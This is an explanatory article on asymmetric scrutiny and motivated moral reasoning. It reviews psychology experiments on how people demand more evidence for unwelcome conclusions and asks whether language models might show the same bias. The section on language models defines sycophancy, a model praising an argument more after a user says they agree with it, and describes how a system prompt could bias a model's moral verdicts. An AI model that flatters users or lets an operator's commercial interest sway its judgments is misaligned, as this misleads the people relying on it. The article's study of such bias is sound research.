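# Asymmetric scrutiny of arguments as a sign of motivated moral reasoning in people and language models

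## What asymmetric scrutiny is and why it may reveal motivated reasoning

Asymmetric scrutiny is the habit of looking harder for faults in an argument against some conclusion than in an equally good argument for it, or of being quicker to call something a fault. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s and mostly treat it as a sign of motivated reasoning, people's tendency to reach the conclusions they want to reach. Researchers have since begun to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something similar when they judge moral questions.

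A man eats meat and wants to keep eating it. He reads that most people in one town think eating meat is acceptable, and that it is therefore acceptable. That sounds right to him. Then he reads that most people in another town think eating meat is wrong, and that it is therefore wrong. This time he asks how many people answered the survey and whether majorities have been wrong about morals before. These are good questions, but they apply equally to the first argument, and he didn't ask them there. The *verdict* is the moral conclusion at issue, here whether eating meat is wrong. An argument is *welcome* to him if it supports the verdict he wants to reach, and *unwelcome* if it opposes that verdict.

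*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) found similar behaviour in scientists. Mahoney asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal to referee a short manuscript on whether rewarding children for a task undermines their interest in it. Behaviourists at the time mostly denied that it does. Every reviewer got the same introduction and methods, but some saw data that supported the behaviourist view, and others saw data that contradicted it because Mahoney had swapped two of the curves. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results supported that view and 2.4 when they contradicted it.

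The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section described splitting eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and a later table showed data for twelve. The contradiction was pointed out by 25% of the reviewers with welcome results and 71.4% of those with unwelcome results. The groups were small (the percentages work out to 3 of 12 and 10 of 14), and the pattern did not hold among reviewers who got ambiguous data. Of these, 53.8% of those who read a discussion favourable to behaviourism noticed the mistake, compared with 28.6% of those who read an unfavourable one. A much larger trial by Emerson and colleagues, which the European Association of Science Editors summarised in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), had a result consistent with Mahoney's main comparison. Its 210 reviewers found more errors in a paper when it reported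 no difference between treatments than when an otherwise identical version reported a positive finding.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Most later work on why people do this starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an *accuracy goal* want the correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, and use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate to the problem. People with a *directional goal* want to reach a particular conclusion and use the beliefs and methods most likely to lead to it.

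Kunda's evidence for accuracy goals comes largely from experiments that gave people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any answer more attractive. For instance, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions when they judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. This happened only if they were told before seeing the information that they would have to justify their judgments, which suggests that the goal changes how people take in evidence, not merely how cautiously they answer.

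A person can hold an accuracy goal and a directional goal at once. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their expected date, remembered more about that person and liked that person better. Kunda attributes the closer attention to an accuracy goal and the liking to a directional goal. An observer can therefore infer little from close attention alone about which goal is at work. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, also treat the two goals as separate, and note that researchers usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where a directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate.

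Kunda argued that people with directional goals cannot simply believe what they like, because they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer and give up the conclusion if they can't. When experimenters led extraverted students to think that introversion brings success, the students came to see themselves as somewhat less extraverted, but still as extraverts. *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) likewise stresses that people reason their way to the beliefs they want. This makes fault-finding a natural place to look for motive. Flatly refusing to accept an argument looks unreasonable, even to the people refusing, but finding a flaw gives them a reason. A meat-eater who has found one can sincerely feel that he is being careful, without noticing that he let the same flaw pass in another argument a minute earlier.

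The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the difference as two questions, which *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan) explains and tests. When people want a claim to be true, they ask in effect, "Can I believe this?" That standard is easy to meet, because there is some evidence for almost anything. When they want a claim to be false, they ask, "Must I believe this?" Hardly any evidence meets that standard, because almost every study or argument has some weakness.

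To test the idea, Dawson and colleagues used a logic puzzle that only about a fifth of people usually solve. They first gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a questionnaire and told them whether they were high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. The students then checked a claim about a group of monks and rabbis, for example that everyone low in lability had died early. Four cards stood for four men, and the visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". The right choice is to turn over "low" and "late death", since only a man with low lability and a late death could refute the claim. Most people overlook the "late death" card. Of the students whose own type the claim linked to early death, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others.

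The students with a motive to reject the claim were therefore the ones who reasoned well. Asking "Must I believe this?" is often the better way to treat a claim, but it becomes a problem when people ask it only of claims they dislike. When a judge treats two arguments unequally, the mistake may be accepting the welcome argument too easily as much as scrutinizing the unwelcome one too harshly.

### Effort, the bar for a fault, and the weight of a fault

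Scrutiny can be unequal in more than one respect, and the differences matter for anyone who wants to measure it.

The most obvious asymmetry is in effort. People can spend longer on an unwelcome argument and search it more thoroughly. *Motivated Thinking*, by Molden and Higgins, describes an experiment in which women read a report linking caffeine to health risks. The women whom the report threatened most put the most effort into finding flaws, and they found the most. It also describes work in which experimenters kept people mentally busy while they judged unfavourable evidence. Those people became much less critical, so the extra effort seems to cause some of the harshness. Effort also includes deciding when to stop. An essay at Read the Sequences, a website of writings on rationality, compares this to buying a house, where the number of options isn't fixed and the buyer has to decide when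 they have seen enough. Someone who stops as soon as the evidence looks good, and keeps going while it looks bad, will tend to reach the conclusion they wanted. Ditto and Lopez built their experiments on medical self-tests around this kind of choice.

People can also shift their standard for what counts as a fault. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives an example from an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study design compared murder rates across states. When its results favoured deterrence, a supporter of the death penalty praised the "carefully selected group of states". When results from the same design pointed against deterrence, another supporter complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". Both were judging how the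 states were chosen, but because they were two different people, their remarks illustrate a shifting standard without proving that either person had one.

Finally, a judge can notice the same fault on both sides and let it count for more on one. In an experiment by Ditto and others that Molden and Higgins describe, everyone "tested positive" for an invented enzyme. Half heard that the enzyme was good for their health and half that it was bad. Some also heard that the test wrongly reported the enzyme in 10% of cases. People with good news still rated the test as highly valid, while people with bad news largely dismissed it. But when people with bad news heard that the error rate was 0.05%, they trusted the result only somewhat more, so the error rate cannot have been their whole objection.

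A simple count of objections does not separate these components. Someone could list two faults in each of two arguments but reject only the one he dislikes because of them, and the equal counts would not show that he treated the arguments differently. Hutmacher and colleagues similarly distinguish between the amount and the kind of processing people do, and they conclude that researchers still cannot say how much each contributes in a given case.

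### Comparing treatment without knowing the right answer

Motives are likely to influence moral judgments. Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2009) argue in *Motivated Moral Reasoning* that motives can change how responsible people hold someone for an act, and even which moral principles they apply to it. But it is hard to show that someone is judging a moral question unfairly, because questions such as whether eating meat is wrong have no agreed answer to compare their judgment with.

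MacCoun classifies the ways of demonstrating bias, only some of which require knowing the correct answer. A researcher can compare a judgment with the truth, which works for the length of a line but poorly for the morality of an act. A researcher can also change something that should make no difference and see whether the judgment changes. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, trace this second method to the principle of invariance, an axiom of rational choice that says irrelevant changes in how information is presented should not affect a judgment. They apply it using "matched" information, which is as identical as possible except for the side it favours.

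For arguments, the tool is a *matched argument pair*, meaning two arguments for opposite verdicts that are as alike as possible in form, length, evidence and faults. The arguments from the two towns are such a pair. Suppose both have the same true quality, *q*, which nobody knows. A judge rates the welcome argument at *q* + *a* and the unwelcome one at *q* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the judge's errors. Subtracting the second rating from the first cancels *q* and leaves *a* − *b*. If that difference is not zero, the judge has rated equally good arguments differently, whichever verdict is right. The difference doesn't show which rating is off. A difference of zero also doesn't show that someone is a good judge, since a person who accepts every argument uncritically will score zero too.

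If one argument is really better than the other, the difference in their ratings looks like bias. One remedy is to give the same pair to people on both sides. A real difference in quality should shift everyone's ratings in the same direction, whereas a difference in motive should shift the two sides' ratings in opposite directions. For their review of political experiments, Ditto and colleagues accepted only studies that included both liberals and conservatives. They excluded studies whose materials were only loosely matched. Taber and Lodge's work with persuasive essays was left out because the essays for the two sides differed too much in content. The review also required that people rate the information itself, such as the quality of a study's methods. This matters because a person can accept that an argument is good and still reject its conclusion on other grounds.

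People often already believe what they want to be true, so even when two arguments are well matched, a judge's unequal ratings could come from desire or from a strong *prior*, the probability the judge gives a claim before seeing the new argument. An argument is *belief-consistent* if it fits the verdict the judge already holds and *belief-inconsistent* if it conflicts with that verdict, whether or not the judge wants the verdict to be true. For example, a smoker who knows that smoking kills would welcome an argument that it is harmless, but the argument is belief-inconsistent. Hutmacher and colleagues list the difficulty of separating desire from prior belief among the field's unsolved problems. A strong prior can sometimes justify checking a surprising argument more closely, so asymmetric scrutiny is evidence of motivated reasoning but not proof.

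### What it can mean for a language model to prefer a verdict

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. It writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. A *system prompt* is text that a company or developer places before the user's conversation to set the model's role and rules. Users usually can't see it. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. It may include objections the model raised and dropped, but it doesn't necessarily record everything that shaped the answer. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to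 side with the user, for example by praising an argument more warmly after the user claims to agree with it.

Training, a system prompt or a user's stated opinion could each bias a model towards one verdict. Kunda defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a reasoning task, and deliberately left open how the mind represents such motives. She was writing about people, but "preference" can also describe a model's bias without implying that the model feels anything, just as a chess program prefers one move to another in the sense that it reliably picks it.

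A consistent lean toward one conclusion isn't enough to show that a model has a preference, because a model that always answers "wrong" may just have a strong prior. Better evidence is a lean that shifts in response to information irrelevant to the question. Suppose a system prompt mentions that the company running the chatbot sells meat, which has no bearing on whether eating meat is wrong. If the model then concludes more often that eating meat isn't wrong, the prompt has given it a preference in the behavioural sense. Researchers can then check whether the model also writes more objections to arguments that eating meat is wrong, or treats the same fault as more serious in those arguments. They need to establish the preference first, because if unequal scrutiny were the only evidence for it, using the preference to explain the scrutiny would be circular.

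For unequal treatment of two arguments to be a sign of motivated reasoning, the task must also have been to assess both fairly. MacCoun distinguishes motivated bias from advocacy, the selective use of evidence to promote a position, which he considers defensible when everyone understands that it is advocacy. A model that argues for the meat industry because its system prompt tells it to is following instructions, like a lawyer following a brief.

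## Experiments on how much evidence people demand

Researchers can measure scrutiny by letting people gather evidence themselves and recording when they stop. Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported three such experiments in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They found that people needed less evidence to reach a conclusion they wanted than one they didn't.

In the first experiment, people judged which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work with the one they chose. They examined information one piece at a time and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. They needed less information to decide that a student was the less intelligent one if they disliked him. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, wrote that people who disliked the student "turned over a few cards,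 shrugged and called it a day". People who liked him kept turning over cards, looking for a reason to say something nice.

The other two experiments used a fake medical test. People put a drop of saliva on a paper strip that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result. When an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency, people took longer to accept the result and were more likely to retest themselves. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and rated it as less accurate.

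### The quantity-of-processing account

Ditto and Lopez explained these results by how much people think. People have little reason to think further about a welcome result, so they take it at face value. They think harder about an unwelcome one and find other explanations for it, such as a faulty strip or an unusual breakfast. On this *quantity-of-processing* account, preference changes how much people think before they stop, but not necessarily how they weigh any single piece of evidence.

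If that is right, people should also be better at telling strong evidence from weak when the evidence is unwelcome, because they pay more attention to it. *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (Ditto and four colleagues, 1998) tested this with the enzyme experiment, in which people with bad news gave much more weight to the test's error rate than people with good news did. The finding that people judge bad news less critically when they are mentally busy supports the account more directly, since it is not obvious why distraction would make people less critical if they were simply hostile to the evidence.

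Jain and Maheswaran found a similar pattern among consumers in *Motivated Reasoning* (2000). They led people to prefer a brand, then showed them a message that agreed with or contradicted that preference and contained strong or weak arguments. In both experiments, people processed the message more systematically when it contradicted their preference.

The account also implies that people should accept an unwelcome claim if the evidence for it is good enough. Dawson and colleagues report that, in other experiments, people who were reluctant to accept a claim usually did so after careful scrutiny when the evidence was solid. The enzyme experiment is less encouraging, since people who got bad news trusted the test only somewhat more when its error rate was tiny.

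People in the saliva experiments may have had a more innocent reason to double-check unfavourable results: most people are healthy, so a sign of illness is surprising. Ditto and colleagues addressed this possibility in *Spontaneous Skepticism* (2003) by making the favourable and unfavourable results objectively equally likely. Participants were still more sceptical of the unfavourable result. The rarity of the disease therefore can't be the whole explanation, though participants may still have expected good news for themselves whatever the stated odds. Hahn and Harris discuss the broader Bayesian objection, about how far prior beliefs can justify such differences, in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (2014).

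Caution would often give people more reason to retest after a good result than after a bad one. A false alarm leads to worry and perhaps needless treatment, but a false all-clear can leave a dangerous condition untreated.

### How early stopping biases a fair weighing

A person can weigh every piece of evidence fairly and still favour the conclusion they want by choosing when to stop looking. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a product she likes harms the people who make it. She starts by thinking that "harmless" and "harmful" are equally likely. She then reads independent reports, each with a two-in-three chance of being correct, and keeps a tally, adding 1 for each report that points to "harmless" and subtracting 1 for each that points to "harmful". Counting the reports equally is fair because they are equally reliable.

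Let *p* be the chance that a report points to "harmless", and let *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. If she accepts "harmless" when the tally reaches +*a* and "harmful" when it reaches −*b*, the chance that she ends up with "harmless" is

(1 − *r*^*b*) / (1 − *r*^(*a*+*b*)).

With equal thresholds of +2 and −2, she is wrong 20% of the time, whichever verdict is true. Suppose instead that she accepts "harmless" at +1 but "harmful" only at −3. She would then misjudge 1 in 15 harmless products (about 7%) and 7 in 15 harmful ones (about 47%). Over many products, half of them harmful, she would call 70% of the total harmless.

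At +1 she should be 67% confident that the product is harmless, and at −3 she should be 89% confident that it is harmful. If she reported those numbers, they would be accurate, and her average probability for "harmless" across all her searches would still be 50%. The bias comes from treating the two stopping points as equally good grounds for a verdict. Someone who remembers only "I looked into it and it's fine" has forgotten how strong the evidence was, and so can't correct for the bias.

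People don't seem to make that correction reliably. In the experiments in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people who sought out positively biased information formed more positive beliefs, and held them with more confidence than beliefs based on less biased, more accurate information. These participants chose what kind of information to see rather than when to stop looking, but they also failed to allow for how they had gathered it.

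*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) tested biased stopping in a game where the experimenters knew the correct answer. The 84 participants watched telephones and televisions pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone factory, which mostly made telephones, or a television factory, which mostly made televisions. They could watch for as long as they liked, earning points for correct answers and losing points for wrong ones. Each participant also gained points for visiting one type of factory and lost points for visiting the other, regardless of their answer. This gave them a reason to hope they were in one type of factory, but no reason to say so unless they believed it.

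They still leaned towards the factory they hoped for. They watched fewer items before concluding that they were in it, and they needed a smaller share of those items to support that conclusion. They misjudged 31% of the unwelcome factories and 25% of the welcome ones. This distortion is much milder than the one in the example of the woman and her reports. Her "harmless" verdicts are clearly less reliable than her "harmful" ones, whereas Gesiarz and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers.

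To find out where the lean came from, Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a running total that moves between two thresholds as evidence comes in. A preference could give the total a head start towards the welcome threshold. This has the same effect as the woman's unequal thresholds, because accepting at +1 and −3 from a tally of 0 is equivalent to accepting at +2 and −2 from a tally of +1. A preference could also change the *drift rate*, the speed at which the total moves as evidence arrives. The best-fitting model included both effects. The head start was small, at 0.512 where 0.5 is neutral, and appeared in 62% of participants. The bias in drift rate appeared in 87%.

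More evidence tends to erase the effect of a biased starting point, whereas a bias in drift can persist or grow as evidence accumulates. Gesiarz and colleagues interpret the drift bias as people giving more credence to desirable evidence. If so, the amount of processing explains only part of the result, because people also weighed the evidence unequally. A second experiment with 92 people found the same pattern.

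Biased stopping also occurs with moral questions. In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) studied people who could gain by acting selfishly but also wanted to think well of themselves. They were more likely to keep gathering information if the evidence so far indicated that selfishness would hurt others, and more likely to stop if it indicated that selfishness was harmless. Yet Chen and Heese found no evidence that the selfish motive left others worse off, and they suggest that the biased search itself is the reason. Presumably people who keep looking after bad news learn things they would otherwise have missed. The woman in the example makes fewer mistakes overall (27%) than someone who believes the first report they read (33%), although more of her mistakes harm other people.

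Outside the laboratory, demanding more evidence can look like a virtue even when it is motivated. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, an essay on Read the Sequences, gives the example of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher smoked and consulted for tobacco firms, which may have given him a motive to keep the question open. The essay suggests being suspicious when someone stops at a comfortable conclusion although more evidence would be quick and cheap to get, or postpones an uncomfortable one until somebody has done a slow and expensive study.

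### Testing an unwelcome rule

A different kind of experiment tests whether people check the right evidence. Dawson and colleagues adapted a logic puzzle called the *Wason selection task*. In the original version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants have to pick only the cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. Many people choose the 4, but it can't break the rule, which allows consonants to have even numbers too. To test "if *p*, then *q*", one has to check the cases where *p* is true and the cases where *q* is false.

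Dawson and colleagues made the task easier in the experiment about emotional lability and early death by telling people to choose exactly two cards. In their second study, they removed this restriction and had people test stereotypes. Eighty students, in pairs or small groups, thought of a stereotype about a group they belonged to, and the experimenter turned one person's suggestion into a rule such as "All women are bad drivers". The students then chose which of four people they would need to know more about to test the rule.

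| Rule the students tested | Number of students | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, about their own group | 31 | 52% |
| Negative, about another group | 25 | 16% |
| Positive, about their own group | 14 | 14% |
| Positive, about another group | 10 | 20% |

Nearly everyone in both studies picked the *p* card. The threatened students did better because they also picked the not-*q* card, which people usually overlook.

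People know the stereotypes about their own group better than outsiders do, which might explain the result. Dawson and colleagues point out that familiarity should also have helped with positive stereotypes, and it didn't. But this is a weak check, because only 24 students tested a positive stereotype, and four of them solved the task. Disbelief in the stereotype is harder to rule out as an explanation. A woman may know plenty of women who drive well, and earlier experiments cited by Dawson and colleagues found that people do better on the task when they already suspect that the rule is false. The lability study is less open to this objection because few people can have had firm views about whether changeable emotions shorten the lives of monks.

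The lability study also bears on the quantity-of-processing account. Everyone had to choose two cards, so the threatened students' advantage came from which cards they chose. They may have thought for longer before choosing, but Dawson and colleagues note that offering people money for the right answer does little to improve their performance, so general effort doesn't seem to be enough. The researchers conclude that people aim to confirm welcome claims and to find exceptions to unwelcome ones. They don't claim that the threatened students became better logicians, and they doubt that the advantage would carry over to an abstract version of the puzzle.

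### Where the effect fails to appear

Some later experiments found no such bias. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) reports three studies of consumer choices in which people did not favour information supporting their preferred product before they had made a choice, whether the products were cheap or expensive. This measure differs from stopping time, because someone can read evenly about two products and still stop when the evidence favours the one they prefer. But the result counts against the idea that every preference distorts the search for evidence.

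*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) found, in experiments with more than 1,500 people, that on average they didn't trust good news more than bad news about matters such as cancer survival rates, infant mortality and other people's happiness. The estimate was precise. The news could make people feel better or worse about the world, but it had no bearing on their own abilities or interests, so asymmetric scrutiny may depend on a personal stake. That fits the Wason results, where an unpleasant rule about somebody else's group didn't improve performance. It also fits the saliva test, where people's own health was at issue, and the factory game, where they stood to win or lose points. These experiments give more reason to expect asymmetric scrutiny from a meat-eater judging whether eating meat is wrong, who has a comparable stake, than from someone judging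 a stranger's conduct, who may not have one.

### What time, retests and items inspected can show

These measures have an advantage over asking people how critical they were, because people may not know or may not admit it. But the same behaviour can have several causes, and time is the most ambiguous of the three measures. People may spend little time on evidence because they have accepted it or because they have dismissed it. *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, a review of how people decide whether to cooperate, describes the reverse of the saliva-test pattern: people quickly dismiss information that conflicts with their beliefs and put more effort into absorbing information that fits them. Both patterns favour the belief a person already holds, so a researcher could not tell from reading times alone which belief a person favoured.

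The number of items people inspect has a similar problem, because looking more can be a sign of attachment rather than doubt. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people made a visual judgment and could then gather more information before deciding whether to revise it. They looked more at the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident. They were then more likely to stick with it, even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what people saw.

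People may gather evidence in a biased way even when they don't favour a particular conclusion. Hunt, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Approach-Induced Biases in Human Information Sampling*, analysed more than 3 million decisions by 32,445 people in a gambling task. They found three departures from the optimal strategy for gathering information, and linked them to a basic tendency to approach things associated with reward.

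A retest is a clearer sign of doubt, since people have little reason to repeat a test they fully trust. But it doesn't show whether checking was a mistake. In the saliva experiments, retesting may have been sensible, and accepting a single unchanged strip as proof of good health may have been careless.

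## Experiments in which people rate arguments on both sides

To study how people judge evidence they have already seen, rather than when they stop looking for more, researchers give everyone arguments for and against the same position and ask how good each argument is. People usually rate an argument as stronger if they already accept its conclusion, which psychologists call the *prior belief effect*. Most of these experiments measured what people believed, not what they wanted to be true, so they compare arguments that fit people's beliefs with arguments that don't.

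### Two studies of the death penalty

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers swapped the two studies' results for some students, so a weakness in one method could not explain why supporters and opponents disagreed.

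The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the averages:

| | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding that it doesn't | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Participants' ratings of how convincing they found the studies followed the same pattern. Guess and Coppock found this pattern again when they repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people. Supporters rated the study on their own side 3.2 points higher than the other one, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher.

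Lord and colleagues first showed students who supported or opposed the death penalty only the results of each study, then details of its method, criticisms of it and the researchers' replies. After reading only the results, both groups reported shifting their views in the direction of each study. After reading the rest, supporters reported that even the unfavourable study had left them more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported that even the favourable study had left them more against it. This suggests that people need something to find fault with before they can turn an unwelcome result to their advantage. The 2014 replication supports this idea less, because people there reported hardly any shift towards the unwelcome result even before they saw the criticisms.

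### Seven issues and one short argument per side

Supplying ready-made criticisms may have encouraged students to find faults they would otherwise have missed, so Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, used short arguments without commentary. They also wanted to know whether the effect extended beyond the death penalty.

They surveyed 112 students at the University of Michigan and picked seven issues on which the students were about evenly divided: abolishing the death penalty, hitting a child, hiring quotas for minorities, parental consent for minors' abortions, adoption by gay and lesbian couples, death sentences for murderers under 16, and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. On every issue except death sentences for under-16s, how much students said they knew was unrelated to which side they took.

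Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. The argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death. The argument for keeping it was that an executed person will never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith tried to make every argument moderately strong and to make sure people could object to it without simply rejecting its conclusion.

Four to six weeks after the survey, 54 of the students rated all 14 arguments from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong). They were asked to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and told explicitly that this was different from whether the conclusion was true. The arguments for the two sides received nearly equal average ratings, 3.53 and 3.57. Average reading times were also close, at 12.4 and 11.8 seconds. These averages are informative because the students were evenly split on each issue. If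 most had opposed the death penalty, a good argument for keeping it might have received a low average because few students liked its conclusion.

Edwards and Smith found large differences when they separated the ratings by belief. On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the argument against their belief about half as strong as the argument for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing argument. Students with moderate views showed the same tendency on all 14 arguments, but it was statistically significant for only four.

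The two exceptions were death sentences for under-16s and blood alcohol checks, where belief made no significant difference to ratings or reading times. Students had reported knowing least about these two issues and had relatively weak feelings about them. Edwards and Smith suggest that students were less motivated to attack arguments about unfamiliar issues. Students may also have had less knowledge to use against those arguments.

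In the second part of the experiment, students saw one conclusion for each issue and had three minutes to write down the thoughts that came to mind. On the same five issues, students who disagreed with the conclusion wrote more refutations of it than students who agreed. They also wrote more thoughts in total, although this difference was significant on only three of the five issues. Two judges who didn't know the students' views classified the thoughts and almost always agreed, so the judges' expectations are unlikely to have produced the result.

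These lists are weaker evidence of unequal fault-finding than they may seem, because the students were responding to a conclusion with no argument attached, after they had rated the arguments. Someone who reads "the death penalty should be abolished" and disagrees will naturally think of reasons to keep it. Those reasons show which side the person is on, but not that they examined the premise about innocent people more harshly than the premise about repeat offenders.

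### How disagreement might lead to fault-finding

Edwards and Smith explain their results with a model of how people search their memories:

1. Reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including what the reader already believes about the issue.
2. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for something that would undermine it.
3. The search can turn up evidence against the premise or against the conclusion.
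4. The reader combines what the search finds with other considerations and judges how strong the argument is.

An argument that fits readers' beliefs doesn't trigger the second step, so they miss objections they could have thought of. *Disconfirmation bias* is this tendency to spend more time on arguments that conflict with one's beliefs and to come up with more counterarguments to them. The model resembles Ditto and Lopez's quantity-of-processing account of their fake medical test, but the trigger is a conflict with a belief rather than bad news about oneself.

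The prior belief effect alone would not support this model over its rivals. On the *differential storage* account, people remember more arguments for their own side, so whatever argument they read, most of what comes to mind favours what they already believe, and their ratings follow. In Kunda's rival account, people search memory for support for the conclusion they prefer, whichever side the argument takes. After reading an argument on either side, a death-penalty supporter would look for reasons to think that the death penalty deters murder.

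Edwards and Smith derived different predictions from these accounts. Both rival accounts imply that people should come up with the same number of thoughts for each side, and Kunda's also implies equal reading times. People spent longer reading arguments that contradicted their beliefs and listed more thoughts about them, which favours the disconfirmation model.

One less interesting explanation for the extra time is that people may feel they need more justification to reject an argument than to accept it. Edwards and Smith reply that they asked students to rate arguments, not to accept or reject them, and that students gave their ratings before listing their thoughts.

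People may also read arguments for their own side faster because they have come across them before. Edwards and Smith tried to choose familiar arguments for both sides, but they didn't measure how familiar each one was. They cite reading times from a second experiment as evidence against this explanation, but that experiment was done on paper and didn't record reading times. Their better evidence against it is that people who read for longer also tended to list more thoughts. Familiarity could still account for some of the difference in reading time.

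### Emotional conviction

In Edwards and Smith's model, disagreement sets off a search for faults, but they leave open whether people do this to protect their self-esteem, to keep their beliefs consistent or even to be accurate. In their second experiment, they examined motive more directly by comparing people who held equally extreme views but cared about them to different degrees.

Researchers gave 212 Brown University students a survey about the death penalty that included a 14-question knowledge test. They kept only students with middling scores, so that differences in knowledge would not be mistaken for differences in feeling. The final sample had 85 students, 46 opposed to the death penalty and 39 in favour. All of them rated the same argument against the death penalty and then listed their thoughts.

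Supporters of the death penalty rated an argument against it as much weaker than opponents did, and supporters with strong feelings rated it as weaker still. Supporters with strong feelings also came up with more refutations than other supporters, but opponents with strong feelings didn't come up with more thoughts in favor of the argument than other opponents.

This fits the idea that motivation matters but doesn't prove it. Edwards and Smith measured emotional conviction rather than assigning it at random, so the people who felt strongly may have differed from the others in other ways. The overall interaction between emotional conviction and belief in the strength ratings was also not quite statistically significant (p = .07).

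Both groups judged exactly the same words because they rated a single argument, but this design could not rule out that death-penalty supporters were harsher judges of arguments in general. Edwards and Smith checked this against their first experiment, where everyone had rated arguments on both sides. On the death penalty and most of the other issues they checked, neither supporters nor opponents gave lower ratings overall.

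People often repeat themselves when they list objections, and supporters with strong feelings did so more. One student in the first experiment wrote that gay couples could give a child as much care as heterosexual couples, then added that they could give as much monitoring and financial support. Edwards and Smith counted such variations as instances of one objection. Counting them separately could make a repetitive person seem thorough. Edwards and Smith thought it could sometimes be rational for people to check arguments that conflict with their beliefs more closely, but not to count the same objection twice.

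### Arguments from real political campaigns

Political arguments are usually longer and more heated than one-sentence arguments, and harder to match. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two studies of whether people could judge them fairly, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The arguments were about affirmative action and gun control. Taber and Lodge took them from interest groups and edited them to similar length and complexity. They asked each student to be even-handed and to rate four arguments on each side of an issue.

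The students still showed the prior belief effect, which Taber and Lodge call the *prior attitude effect*. In regressions, students' attitudes before the task predicted which side's arguments they would rate as stronger. When students listed their thoughts, they mostly argued against the arguments they disagreed with and accepted the ones they agreed with.

Students spent longer reading arguments they disagreed with, but the overall difference was not quite significant (p = .068). The ratings and the lists of thoughts are therefore better evidence for the bias than the reading times.

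The bias was stronger among students who knew more about politics. Taber and Lodge think this is because knowledge gives people more to say against arguments they dislike. That may also help explain why Edwards and Smith found no bias on the two issues their students knew least about. Education alone therefore seems unlikely to remove the bias, since it could make people better at finding faults without making them apply the same standard to both sides.

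Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009), in *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, extended the work to eight local and national issues and varied the format of the arguments. People again seemed unable to set aside their prior beliefs, and the format made no difference. The strength of the bias depended on people's political knowledge and on how strong their attitudes already were.

In *The Politics of Motivation* (2012), the political scientist James Druckman argued that Taber and Lodge's experiments, whose internal logic he did not dispute, may substantially overstate how much motivated reasoning there is in real politics, where people can also have reasons to be accurate. Taber and Lodge asked their students to be even-handed, but a student who misjudged an argument about gun control lost nothing by it. Someone deciding whether to support a new school in their town may have to live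 with the result and explain their choice to neighbours.

The choice of issues also affects the results. Edwards and Smith used questions that divided students about evenly, and the bias disappeared on the two least familiar ones. Their results show that the bias can be large on familiar, divisive issues, but not how often it affects the many political questions on which people have no settled view.

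### What the matching leaves open

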